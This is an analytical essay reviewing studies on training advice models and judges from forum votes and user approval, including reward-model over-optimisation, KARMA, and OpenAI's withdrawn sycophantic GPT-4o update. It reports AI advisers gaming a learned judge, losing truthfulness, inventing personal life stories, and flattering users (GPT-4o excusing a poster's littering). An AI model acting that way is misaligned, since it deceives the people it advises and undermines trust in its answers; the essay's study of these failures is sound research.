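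The judge was clearly better than guessing, since 57.5 percent is more than four standard errors above 50. On the easier comparison, it beat GPT-4-Turbo by 0.3 points, or three threads. So training on more than 9,000 threads let a very small model match a much larger one at predicting this forum's votes, and perhaps do better on close comparisons.

The human evaluators did much better than either. The team recruited ten people through a university's online community to judge which of two answers was more helpful in 300 random samples. Kim and colleagues take the similarity between the evaluators' 67 percent agreement with the votes and the ratio of votes between the top two answers, 71 to 32, as a sign that votes are a good proxy for helpfulness. But the two figures measure different things. The top answer might get 69 percent of the pair's votes because most readers preferred it, or because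 fewer of them saw the other answer. The evaluators' 83 percent agreement with the votes when comparing the best and last answers is better evidence, though it shows only that votes can separate good answers from poor ones.

A judge could exceed 67 percent, because it can learn the forum's tastes from thousands of threads, whereas the evaluators were giving their own opinions. A stronger model trained on the same votes might well outperform them.

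### What the judge learned to prefer

To see how the judge differed from GPT-4-Turbo, the team took 300 test pairs on which the two disagreed, so exactly one of them matched the votes on each pair. Annotators then chose from a list of seven reasons the main one why the winning answer was better. "Constructiveness" meant more comprehensive advice, for example with pros and cons, and "actionability" meant a more realistic and practical solution.

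| Main reason the winner was better | When the judge matched the votes | When GPT-4-Turbo matched the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| Creativity | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Empathy | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| Relevance | 13.7% | 6.6% |
| Constructiveness | 13.7% | 23.7% |
| Readability | 4.2% | 21.0% |
| Ethics | 2.1% | 20.4% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the judge prioritises empathy, actionability and creativity because the forum's majority does, while GPT-4 puts more weight on ethics, readability and constructiveness. Their explanation of the judge's priorities needs qualifying, because the forum's votes also decided the winners in the right-hand column. In about a fifth of those pairs, annotators thought the winner was better mainly because it was more ethical, and the judge chose the other answer. So at least some of the forum's voters seem to have cared about ethics in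 a way the judge failed to learn. We would expect this if the judge's training pairs rarely set an ethical answer against an unethical one.

The survey has other weaknesses. Annotators were explaining a result they already knew, and they could give only one reason. The survey also leaves out the pairs on which the two models agreed, and quite different qualities may have decided those. The team calls the judge's helpfulness score "orthogonal" to harmlessness, meaning unrelated, but a low count for ethics in a survey of disagreements doesn't establish that. Scoring a large set of answers on both measures and calculating the correlation would test the claim directly.

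### Training the advisers

The team started with two models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral. It fine-tuned both on the training threads with supervised learning, making five passes over the data. It then trained two further versions of each fine-tuned model. The PPO version learned to raise the top-five judge's score, and the DPO version learned from the ranking of five human answers to each question. Both used a β of 0.1.

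Rafailov and colleagues had already worked out a form of DPO for ranked lists, which replaces each score in the Plackett-Luce formula with β times the answer's log-ratio. But Kim and colleagues list the ordinary sigmoid loss among their settings, so they probably split each ranking into pairs here too.

They measured helpfulness by having the judge rank an adviser's answer among four human ones. In one test thread, somebody wanted to find out their girlfriend's ring size before proposing. The top human answer, with 125 votes, was to ask her, since the couple should have discussed marriage already. ChatGPT suggested measuring her finger with string while she slept, and the judge ranked this third. Averaging over 1,000 questions evens out the judge's random errors, but not a consistent preference for one style of answer.

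The team measured harmlessness with a classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe, so a score of 1 means it labelled every answer safe. The classifier was trained on *LifeTox*, a dataset from the same two subreddits, with LifeProTips answers as the safe examples and UnethicalLifeProTips answers as the unsafe ones. *LifeTox* reports that the smallest version of the classifier scored 96.5 out of 100 at telling the two forums apart, but only 56 to 69 on three other safety tests. The harmlessness score may therefore partly reflect how much an answer reads like a LifeProTips comment. The classifier could be using length as one clue, because the safe answers in the dataset average 56 words and the unsafe ones 36.

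The team trained Llama 2 on four mixtures of threads to measure the effect of the unethical ones. Before this training, its harmlessness score was 0.78.

| Share of unethical threads | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 14% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

With unethical threads making up the full 14 percent of the training data, supervised fine-tuning made the model more helpful by the judge's measure but lowered its harmlessness to 0.66, meaning the classifier labelled about a third of its answers unsafe. That is more than double the share of unethical threads, which fits the claim that unsafe advice is easier to learn. DPO then recovered most of the lost harmlessness, while PPO made harmlessness slightly worse.

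Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method learns from. They say DPO shifts the adviser toward the mix of advice in the dataset, so it makes the adviser safer whenever the dataset contains a smaller share of unsafe advice than the adviser was already producing. All four rows are consistent with this. PPO shifts the adviser toward whatever the judge scores highly, and they say those scores don't reflect safety. But if the scores were unrelated to safety, PPO should not consistently make the adviser more or less safe, and it lowered harmlessness in every row. The judge may score unsafe answers slightly higher, perhaps because an unscrupulous solution is often practical and creative.

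Removing the unethical threads raised harmlessness by 0.17 to 0.21, more than switching from PPO to DPO, which raised it by 0.10 to 0.14. The team reports that supervised fine-tuning on the ethical threads alone gave comparable helpfulness, so the cleaner data lowered helpfulness only slightly, if at all.

The team also measured how varied the advice was, using BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. DPO's answers were the closest to the human answers in the test threads, scoring 0.30 for Llama 2 against 0.25 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.22 for PPO. The team then compared each adviser's answers with one another to measure repetition. PPO repeated itself least (0.40), followed by DPO (0.43) and supervised fine-tuning (0.47). The order was the same for Mistral on both measures. The team writes that DPO scored highest on both, but by its own numbers supervised fine-tuning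 was the most repetitive.

The team's explanation is that DPO raises the probability of answers already in the dataset, while PPO lets the adviser try new answers and rewards those the judge scores highly. For example, when someone asked how to stop looking at their phone so much, the DPO version of Llama 2 gave a tidy list of seven suggestions, such as setting fixed times to check it. The PPO version was warmer and chattier, and advised the person to meet new people and practise gratitude. It also wrote, "I went a full year not using social media."

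Lu's experiment found that background about the person giving advice makes them seem more competent, and forum comments are full of such background. An adviser model trained on those comments can learn to invent it, since the model has no experience of its own to report. Neither the helpfulness score nor the harmlessness score was designed to detect invented life stories, and the judge may even have rewarded them as empathy.

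PPO's advice ranked as the most helpful by the judge's scores, but this is weak evidence that it was better, because PPO had trained the adviser to raise that same judge's score. The team therefore took 100 responses to test questions and had GPT-4-Turbo and human evaluators compare each method with supervised fine-tuning alone. The human evaluators preferred DPO's answers by 72 to 28 and PPO's by 69 to 21. (PPO's figures don't add up to 100, so they may contain a misprint or leave out ties.) Both methods improved on supervised fine-tuning, but PPO no longer led DPO, and with only 100 comparisons the three-point difference between them is too small to show which is better.

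GPT-4-Turbo preferred DPO's answers by 82 to 18 and PPO's by only 63 to 37. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the weight GPT-4 gives to ethics. The format of the answers could explain it just as well. GPT-4-Turbo also did well on pairs where the winner was more readable or more comprehensive, and DPO's answers tended to be orderly, complete lists. Repeating the comparison without the unethical threads in either training set would help separate the two explanations.

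Kim and colleagues acknowledge that full training might change their results, because they trained the advisers with a memory-saving method that stores the model at low precision and updates only a small set of added parameters. They warn that their harmlessness classifier reflects the two forums' standards of what is unsafe, and recommend using it alongside others. They say that LifeProTips, despite its 23 million users, does not represent the full range of human values, and that optimising for its majority could erase minority preferences.

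## Does tuning beat asking a strong general model?

Instead of tuning a judge on a forum's votes, a developer can describe the forum to a strong general model and ask which comment its members would prefer. The argument for tuning is that nobody has written down most of what a forum's members like. Regular voters can recognize a good answer, but few could list what makes it good, so a judge has to learn from examples. The argument for asking a general model is that it was trained on a great deal of forum discussion. If it has learned how people on a debt forum respond to each other, a short description may be enough, and the developer can skip collecting and cleaning the votes.

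In the thread about the $3,000 loan, a developer might tell a general model that the voters mostly live far from their relatives and like firm repayment plans. The model would then probably rank the repayment plan first. But somebody has to notice this about the voters to put it in a prompt, whereas the votes record it even if nobody does.

Kim and colleagues' tuned judge led GPT-4-Turbo by only 3.5 points on close comparisons, which is too little to settle the matter.

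### Tuned and prompted models on 15 forums

Goyal and colleagues tested both approaches on *VASTU*, their benchmark of Reddit comments, where each model had to tell highly voted comments from low-scoring ones. The comments come from 15 subreddits covering gaming, science, general questions, advice and politics. The team used four-fifths of the comments for training and the rest for testing.

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen unvalued one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The two comments usually come from different threads, and the benchmark leaves out comments with middling scores, so a good AUROC doesn't mean a judge can separate two close answers to the same question.

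The table gives results for models that saw only the comment. ModernBERT and BERT are encoders, which are fairly small models that classify text rather than write it. The team trained a separate copy of each for every subreddit. Gemma and Qwen are small language models with about 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Method | All 15 forums | Advice forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | tuned | 0.74 | 0.74 |
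| BERT | tuned | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | tuned | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | tuned | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | prompted | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Giving GPT-4o the subreddit's name and description raised its score to 0.61, and adding the parent comment raised it to 0.62, the best result for any prompted model. The same additions raised the tuned Gemma to 0.71 and Qwen to 0.70. Three labelled examples from the subreddit helped GPT-4o slightly (0.60), while asking it to reason step by step made it slightly worse (0.56). Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model needs training on a community's own examples to recognise what that community values.

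The three advice subreddits, on money, law and DIY, were close to the average. To see what their voters liked, the team examined a simpler classifier that uses measurable features of the text. In the advice subreddits, polite, supportive and agreeable language was the strongest sign of a highly voted comment, and talking about oneself was also a strong sign. In the science subreddits, comments with either feature were less likely to score highly. Comments that asked questions were less likely to score highly in the advice subreddits.

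Other results in the same study make local taste look less important. A single ModernBERT trained on all 15 subreddits scored 0.73, against an average of 0.74 for the 15 separate copies. The pooled model had far more data, which may have made up for its lack of specialisation, but most of what it learned must have been useful in many of the forums. Tuning also helped no more in gaming than in advice, although gaming forums reward in-jokes that an outsider wouldn't understand. If tuning mainly taught local taste, it should have helped more there. ModernBERT's lead over GPT-4o was 0.16 in both, and Gemma's was 0.03 in gaming and 0.10 in advice.

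Some evidence does favour tuning. DialogRPT, a 2020 model trained to predict comment scores across Reddit, scored only 0.59 without further tuning, so general training on Reddit votes was not enough for that model. But some of the tuned models' lead may come from recognising the style of early comments, which a prompted model is not asked to do.

### Answers of one word

ModernBERT returned a probability for each comment, while the prompted models could answer only HIGH or LOW. With only two possible answers, AUROC is the average of the share of valued comments marked HIGH and the share of the others marked LOW. For example, a model that marked 20 percent of the valued comments HIGH and 96 percent of the others LOW would have an AUROC of 0.58.

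The same model could do much better if it gave a number. If its underlying scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, those error rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74 for a graded score. That assumption may not hold, and the gain might be much smaller. Still, the answer format could account for much of the gap between 0.62 and 0.74.

It probably also explains much of the study's most striking result, that plainly prompted models missed over 80 percent of the comments that communities valued. The prompt asked whether a comment would land in the top 5 percent by upvotes, but half of the test comments were highly voted. A model that took the question literally would rarely answer HIGH. The tuned models had trained on the same even mix as the test.

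Prompts that asked for reasoning or supplied a list of basic human values cut the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points, with little or no improvement in AUROC. The prompts made the models less strict, so the models found many more of the valued comments but were little or no better at telling the two groups apart.

Strictness doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's mistakes. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of them and found that the model often rejected short or funny comments as low effort and marked others down for harmless swearing. It also gave too much credit to comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. The team blames safety training for teaching models to equate desirable with sanitised. That seems plausible for the swearing, but a general preference for longer, more careful answers would explain the rest just as well.

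The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and forum habits may have changed since. The prompted models are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-5-mini is the small version of a 2025 model, so 0.62 is a poor estimate of what a frontier model of late 2026 would score. The prompts also included only three examples, while a current model can read hundreds of labelled comments in one prompt. A fairer test would give a current model hundreds of examples and ask it for a score from 0 to 100.

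### ChatGPT and relationship advice

An earlier study shows how weak prompted models once were at judging advice as people do. In *ChatGPT Giving Relationship Advice*, Hou, Leach and Huang (2024) collected 13,138 posts from Reddit's relationships forum, written from 2015 to 2023. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, then ChatGPT's default model, to rank comments on each post by reliability, first with eight comments per post, then with four, then with only the most and least popular.

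Kendall's tau measured the model's agreement with the votes. It is the share of comment pairs that the model put in the same order as the votes minus the share it put in the opposite order. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The average tau was 0.069 for eight comments, −0.008 for four and −0.188 for two.

Hou and colleagues describe all three as close to zero, but with two comments, a tau of −0.188 means that the model chose the more popular one on only 41 percent of posts. Over more than 10,000 posts, random choices would almost never produce a rate that low, so the model was systematically favouring the less popular comment. Length doesn't explain this, since the model chose the longer comment just 53 percent of the time. The model may have favoured a particular position in the list. Or the popular comments may really have looked less reliable, because the prompt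 asked about reliability, while voters could upvote a comment for being funny.

The model's answers were also barely consistent, with any two runs of the two-comment prompt giving opposite answers about 43 percent of the time. The prompt also asked the model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and nationality in the same reply, which probably didn't help, although a second prompt without those guesses did no better overall. GPT-3.5-turbo is now several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the same posts.

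### Training on an expert's ratings

A developer who distrusts votes can tune a judge on expert ratings instead. Expert ratings are expensive, so it matters whether a few hundred are enough. The best recent test uses philosophical arguments, which resemble advice in that they have no answer key and a judge has to assess what somebody wrote.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents LMCA, a dataset of short texts that argue for a position, along with critiques of each. Experts rated the critiques from 0 to 1. The dataset covers philosophy, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects.

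One position claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts. It argues that Bertie ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to, and all of her beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a poor objection, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

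Six people supplied ratings, but Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater covered 211. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the data in which she had rated all but 16 of 1,461 critiques. A judge tuned on this data therefore learns mostly from one person's ratings.

Her colleagues seem to share her judgment to a fair extent. Four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored some of them. After seven or eight hours of discussion, only three large disagreements remained. But the raters were working together on one project, and a different group of philosophers might have agreed with them less.

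The team scores a model on pairs of critiques of the same position. If the model puts a pair in the same order as the expert, the error is zero. If it reverses them, the error is the gap between the expert's two ratings, and if it ties them, the error is half that gap. Reversing critiques that the expert rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing a 0.45 and a 0.43 gives only 0.02. The final figure is the average error over pairs and then over positions, so 0.11 doesn't mean that the model got 11 percent of pairs wrong. In the 2025 paper, random guessing had an error of 0.173.

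*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to improve on this by fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers ask the model for a digit from 0 to 9, and the judge's score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This yields a graded score without written reasoning, and the same critique always gets the same score.

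They could have trained the model to make this average match the expert's rating. But a model can produce an average of 5 by putting half its probability on 1 and half on 9, which would be an odd way to express a middling opinion. So they trained it to match a whole bell curve centred on the expert's rating:

target for digit k ∝ e^(−(k − r)² / 2σ²)

loss = −Σ (target for digit k) × log(model's probability of digit k)

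Here r is the expert's rating on the digit scale and σ sets the width of the curve. If r is 7 and σ is 1, the target puts about 40 percent on 7, 24 percent on each of 6 and 8, and 5 percent on each of 5 and 9. The loss is small if the model answers 6 and large if it answers 1. This suits ratings that the expert might change by a few hundredths on another day. Unlike Bradley-Terry training, this method also fixes the level of the scores, so a 7 on one question is meant to equal a 7 on another.

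The tuned judge beat the untuned Qwen on all five splits of the data into training and test sets. On one split, three passes over 343 critiques cut the error from 0.1106 to 0.0758, and twelve passes over only 262 critiques cut it to 0.0532, about half the starting figure. The extra passes helped on critiques the model had never seen, even though repeated training can cause overfitting. The researchers tried twelve passes on only one split, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

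Untuned Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to reason before answering, still judged advice better than the tuned models. With three passes, the main models closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus and often matched the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques, especially those written by language models. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or lower. Untuned Qwen scored 29 percent of them at 0.9 or higher, while the tuned judge scored none that high. Preferring fluent but empty answers would be a serious fault in an advice judge too, but correcting it doesn't show that the judge can choose between two good answers.

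A judge might also do well by recognizing who wrote a critique rather than assessing its quality. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and that long critiques by their own team are almost always strong.

The tuned judge kept its lead over the untuned one when the critiques were reworded. That rules out memorised wording as the explanation, but not cues that survive rewording, such as the number of points a critique makes. Translation into Mandarin was a harder test. After three training passes, the tuned judge did worse than untuned Qwen on two of the five splits. On the split with longer training, the Mandarin error was 0.0980 before tuning, 0.0835 after three passes and 0.0547 after twelve, which is close to the English error. The weaker Mandarin results after three passes may therefore be partly due to too little training.

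These tests all treat Cooper's ratings as correct, so a judge that had learned Cooper's personal leanings would apply them to every rewrite and translation and be marked correct for doing so.

### A tuned adviser for teenagers

Tuning can also change the advice itself. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports a randomised experiment with 404 adolescents aged 13 to 17. Each read three realistic dating conflicts with advice from a parent, from ChatGPT or Gemini, or from AskElle, a language model fine-tuned to give relationship advice. Participants rated how much the advice would help them cope, how likely they were to follow it and how much they trusted it.

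The language models beat the parents by about 0.3 standard deviations. Averaged over the three scenarios, AskElle did no better than the general chatbots. But the order in which adolescents saw the advice made a large difference. They preferred the general chatbots' advice when they saw it first, but strongly preferred AskElle's when they saw it third.

The researchers conclude that generic advice is likely to become less effective as young people consult a chatbot repeatedly. They may be right, but three pieces of advice are weak evidence for a claim about months of use. People who have just read two other answers may notice faults they would otherwise have missed, and someone who uses only one chatbot doesn't make that comparison. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, since AskElle's instructions or underlying model may also have differed from the chatbots'.

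The analysis of the wording suggests what tuning might add. Parents tended to dismiss the problem as temporary. The general chatbots were too accommodating and sometimes reinforced an extreme reading of the situation. The most successful answers accepted the adolescent's feelings but questioned their interpretation, then gave clear steps with example scripts. A developer could prompt a general chatbot to answer this way, and it would be useful to know how much of AskElle's advantage would remain.

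### When tuning pays

The answer depends largely on how good the general model is at the task. On LMCA in 2025, GPT-4o had an error of 0.146, not far below random guessing, while GPT-5 had 0.080. According to the 2026 update, scores on a wider index that gives LMCA a 60 percent weight have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August 2026 with 73.6 out of 100.

Models still have some room to improve on LMCA. Its current score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average rating, multiplied by 100, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The dataset's creators put the practical ceiling at about 85, because the ratings themselves are noisy, and tentatively expect the best models to start approaching it within about a year. A judge tuned on a mid-sized model could therefore fall behind an untuned newer one quite soon, unless the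 developer tunes again on a newer model.

Models that get better at matching expert judgment may not get better at predicting votes. GPT-5-mini was well ahead of GPT-4o on LMCA, with an error of 0.103, but behind it in *VASTU*. The one-word answers make that comparison less clear, but it makes sense that better reasoning would help a model more with finding the flaw in an argument than with guessing which joke forum users like.

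Tuning seems to need a manageable amount of data. *VASTU* used about 4,000 training comments per subreddit, which a busy forum produces quickly. Cooper and colleagues say rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 343 ratings would take one expert roughly 30 to 85 hours. If advice takes similar effort to rate, a charity could have a debt counsellor rate enough answers in a few weeks to find out whether tuning helps.

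Tuning should help most when an audience's taste differs greatly from the general one, because a general model will then guess wrong more often. *VASTU* didn't find this pattern. ModernBERT's lead was about the same in all 15 communities, but they were all on Reddit and may be too similar to show a difference. Tuning is probably best suited to audiences with a strong preference that nobody has put into words. If somebody can describe the preference in a paragraph, it takes less work to try giving that paragraph to a general model first.

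A developer can settle the question for a particular forum by holding back several hundred threads and having both the tuned judge and the strongest available general model score the answers, with a description of the forum and plenty of examples in the general model's prompt. If the tuned judge doesn't do better, the remaining reason to tune is cost. Gemma and Qwen are small enough to run cheaply, which matters because training an adviser with PPO requires a score for every draft it writes.

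## What happens when a model is trained to win predicted approval?

A judge that ranks forum comments fairly well can still be a poor target for training an adviser, because training shifts the adviser's answers toward whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it overrates.

Suppose the judge scoring replies to the thread about the $3,000 loan has learned that replies with an exact sum and a date do well. This is a reasonable guide to human comments, because somebody who suggests $150 a month from the first of March has usually thought about the problem. But an adviser trained on the judge's scores can learn to put sums and dates into every reply, even when the brother is ill and needs a doctor more than a repayment schedule. The judge may still score such a reply highly, because it has seen few thoughtless comments with so many figures.

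Random errors cause trouble too. If the adviser writes sixteen drafts and the system keeps the one with the top score, that draft is probably better than average, but the judge has probably overrated it as well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, where a score is the true quality plus an independent error and both follow bell curves:

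expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the errors have the same variance as the quality, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average 1.5 points better than average. If the errors have three times the variance of the quality, it is 0.75 points better. In this simple case, choosing higher-scoring answers never makes the advice worse on average. Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell, so their judges must have made other kinds of errors too.

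### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring this fall with human raters would have been very expensive, so the team replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller judges on most of them. They then optimised advisers against the smaller judges, either by picking the best of n drafts or with PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

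For best-of-n, this formula fitted the results:

true reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The divergence is the log-ratio in the PPO penalty, averaged over the adviser's answers. The true reward starts at zero. The value of a sets how fast it rises at first, and b sets how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. With a = 2 and b = 0.2, the reward peaks at 5 when d = 5. By d = 10 the gain is gone, and further optimisation makes the answers worse than the starting model's.

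These numbers are only an illustration. In best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion drafts. The team's own tests stopped at 60,000 drafts, where d is about 3.2. But a judge with a larger b can do damage much sooner:

| Drafts | d | True reward if b = 0.2 | True reward if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 2.19 | 1.25 |
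| 100 | 1.90 | 3.08 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.68 | 0.13 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.32 | −1.68 |

With the worse judge, a developer should stop at about 12 drafts. The developer could not tell this from the judge's scores, because the top score keeps rising as the adviser writes more drafts.

The formula for PPO is similar, with log d in place of the last d:

true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The values of a and b differ between the two methods. PPO also moves the adviser much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so knowing a safe distance for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

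Larger judges and more data both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the judges barely beat guessing. In these experiments, the commonly used penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping the training early, and it did not improve the true reward at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

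A judge of forum advice may predict votes wrongly, and the votes themselves may favour poor advice. The experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so its curve shows only the first kind of error.

### What later work has changed

Training without a separate judge does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The PPO formula fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d had a similar error, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Correcting for answer length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

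Newer work has also examined how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

achievable gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and K is the divergence the developer allows. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer misses some possible improvement. If K is much larger, the extra optimisation gains nothing and may do harm.

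The team tested the formula by having a gold model of 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and had them choose among as many as 8,192 drafts. The best true reward closely tracked √(log M), even with a third of the labels flipped at random. Plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest judge, and under either formula the gains from more data diminish.

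This is discouraging for a developer with forum votes, because a hundred times as many comparisons would justify only about 1.5 times the divergence (the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2 and that of 1,000,000 is 13.8). The evidence is limited because all the labels came from a model and the team only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and a trained adviser to future work. They also cite studies in which several judges, or deliberately cautious scores, reduced over-optimisation, though according to one of them, using several judges does not eliminate it.

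### KARMA's test of Reddit votes

*KARMA* tests forum votes as a training target. Scott and Roberts trained a judge model with 1 billion parameters to predict whether a Reddit reply would get at least 40 percent of its parent comment's score, using about 360,000 of their 400,000 comments. The judge's input included the post, the parent comment and some competing replies, but not the subreddit, the author or the time. On comments held back from training, its predictions were correct 70.8 percent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.75.

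They then used PPO to train six language models to get higher scores from the judge. They trained one version of each model on ordinary chat prompts and another on Reddit conversations. The chat version isolates the judge's influence because this training included no Reddit threads.

None of the tests involved advice. One measured how well a model recognises humour. Another, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and less negative scores on it are better.

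| Model | Humour: before | Chat | Reddit | Truthfulness: before | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
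| Pythia-6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

In Scott and Roberts's experiments, truthfulness fell for all six models trained on chat prompts. With Reddit conversations, it fell for three models and rose for the three Pythia models, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that factuality fell in every condition. Two of those rises look odd, because the 70-million and 1-billion-parameter models started almost six points apart and finished with nearly identical scores. Both may have learned a similar style of answer that happens to score well on the test.

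The six declines on chat prompts are more informative. Scott and Roberts conclude that the votes reward popular misconceptions, so an adviser becomes less truthful even if it never trains on Reddit text. They may be right, but PPO with a different judge might also have lowered truthfulness. They tried to rule out general forgetting with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which scores barely fell. However, the three Pythia models scored 0.25 or lower before training, no better than guessing on a four-choice test, so they had little measurable knowledge to lose. Training a control adviser against a judge of something other than votes would help show whether the votes caused the declines.

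The humour gains are small, at most 0.029. The highest score is 0.535, while guessing would score 0.5 on a test split evenly between jokes and ordinary text. The models could barely recognise a joke before or after training, so these results are weak evidence that they learned to judge how an audience will react.

*KARMA*'s other main claim is that a judge that predicts votes better can be worse for training a model. Scott and Roberts gave a second judge the subreddit and the posting time, which raised its AUROC from 0.750 to 0.772. Training with the original judge lowered Falcon-1B's toxicity score from 0.058 to 0.041, but training with the second judge raised it to 0.100. The second judge also led to more sycophancy, and humour recognition dropped slightly below its starting level.

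They explain this as shortcut learning. Subreddit and posting time help to predict votes, so a judge that can see them may learn less from the reply's wording. An adviser can't change either of them to improve its answer. This explanation is plausible, but ordinary chat prompts don't have a subreddit or posting time, so the second judge may also have done worse because those inputs were missing or meaningless.

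They tried the second judge on only one other model, Pythia-1B. It did worse than the original judge on bias and very slightly worse on humour, but better on toxicity and marginally better on sycophancy. The claim therefore rests mostly on one model with a billion parameters. Scott and Roberts (2026) report improved humour and engagement in the abstract of an earlier paper, *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, but they write in *KARMA* that the earlier paper contained no empirical evaluation, so it adds little support.

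The advisers in *KARMA* had at most 8 billion parameters. A frontier model has far more knowledge, and its developers would combine several training signals. The study is a reason to check truthfulness after training on votes, but it doesn't show how much truthfulness a large model would lose.

### Approval from the person who asks

Forum votes come mostly from onlookers, while chatbot companies more often collect approval from the person who asked the question, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. That person knows whether the answer fits their situation but also has a stake in hearing that they were right.

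In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and, among other things, changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the problem, but because several changes were made together, the episode does not show what training on thumbs data alone would do.

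The checks before release also relied heavily on approval. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

A more accurate judge would not have prevented this. The users in the trial really did like the model, so a judge that predicted their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings perfectly would have pushed the adviser the same way. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might help with advice that goes badly within a few weeks. It would help less when the advice harms somebody who doesn't get to rate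 it, such as the brother in the loan thread.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. It may make sense to treat thumbs-down data differently, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas people can press thumbs-up because an answer was useful or because it was nice to them.

### Models against Reddit's verdicts

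On Reddit's Am I the Asshole forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and commenters give a verdict. This lets researchers compare what models tell the asker with what onlookers think. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses these posts in ELEPHANT, a test of how far models go to protect a person's self-image.

One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. Commenters found the poster at fault, reasoning that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o found the poster not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

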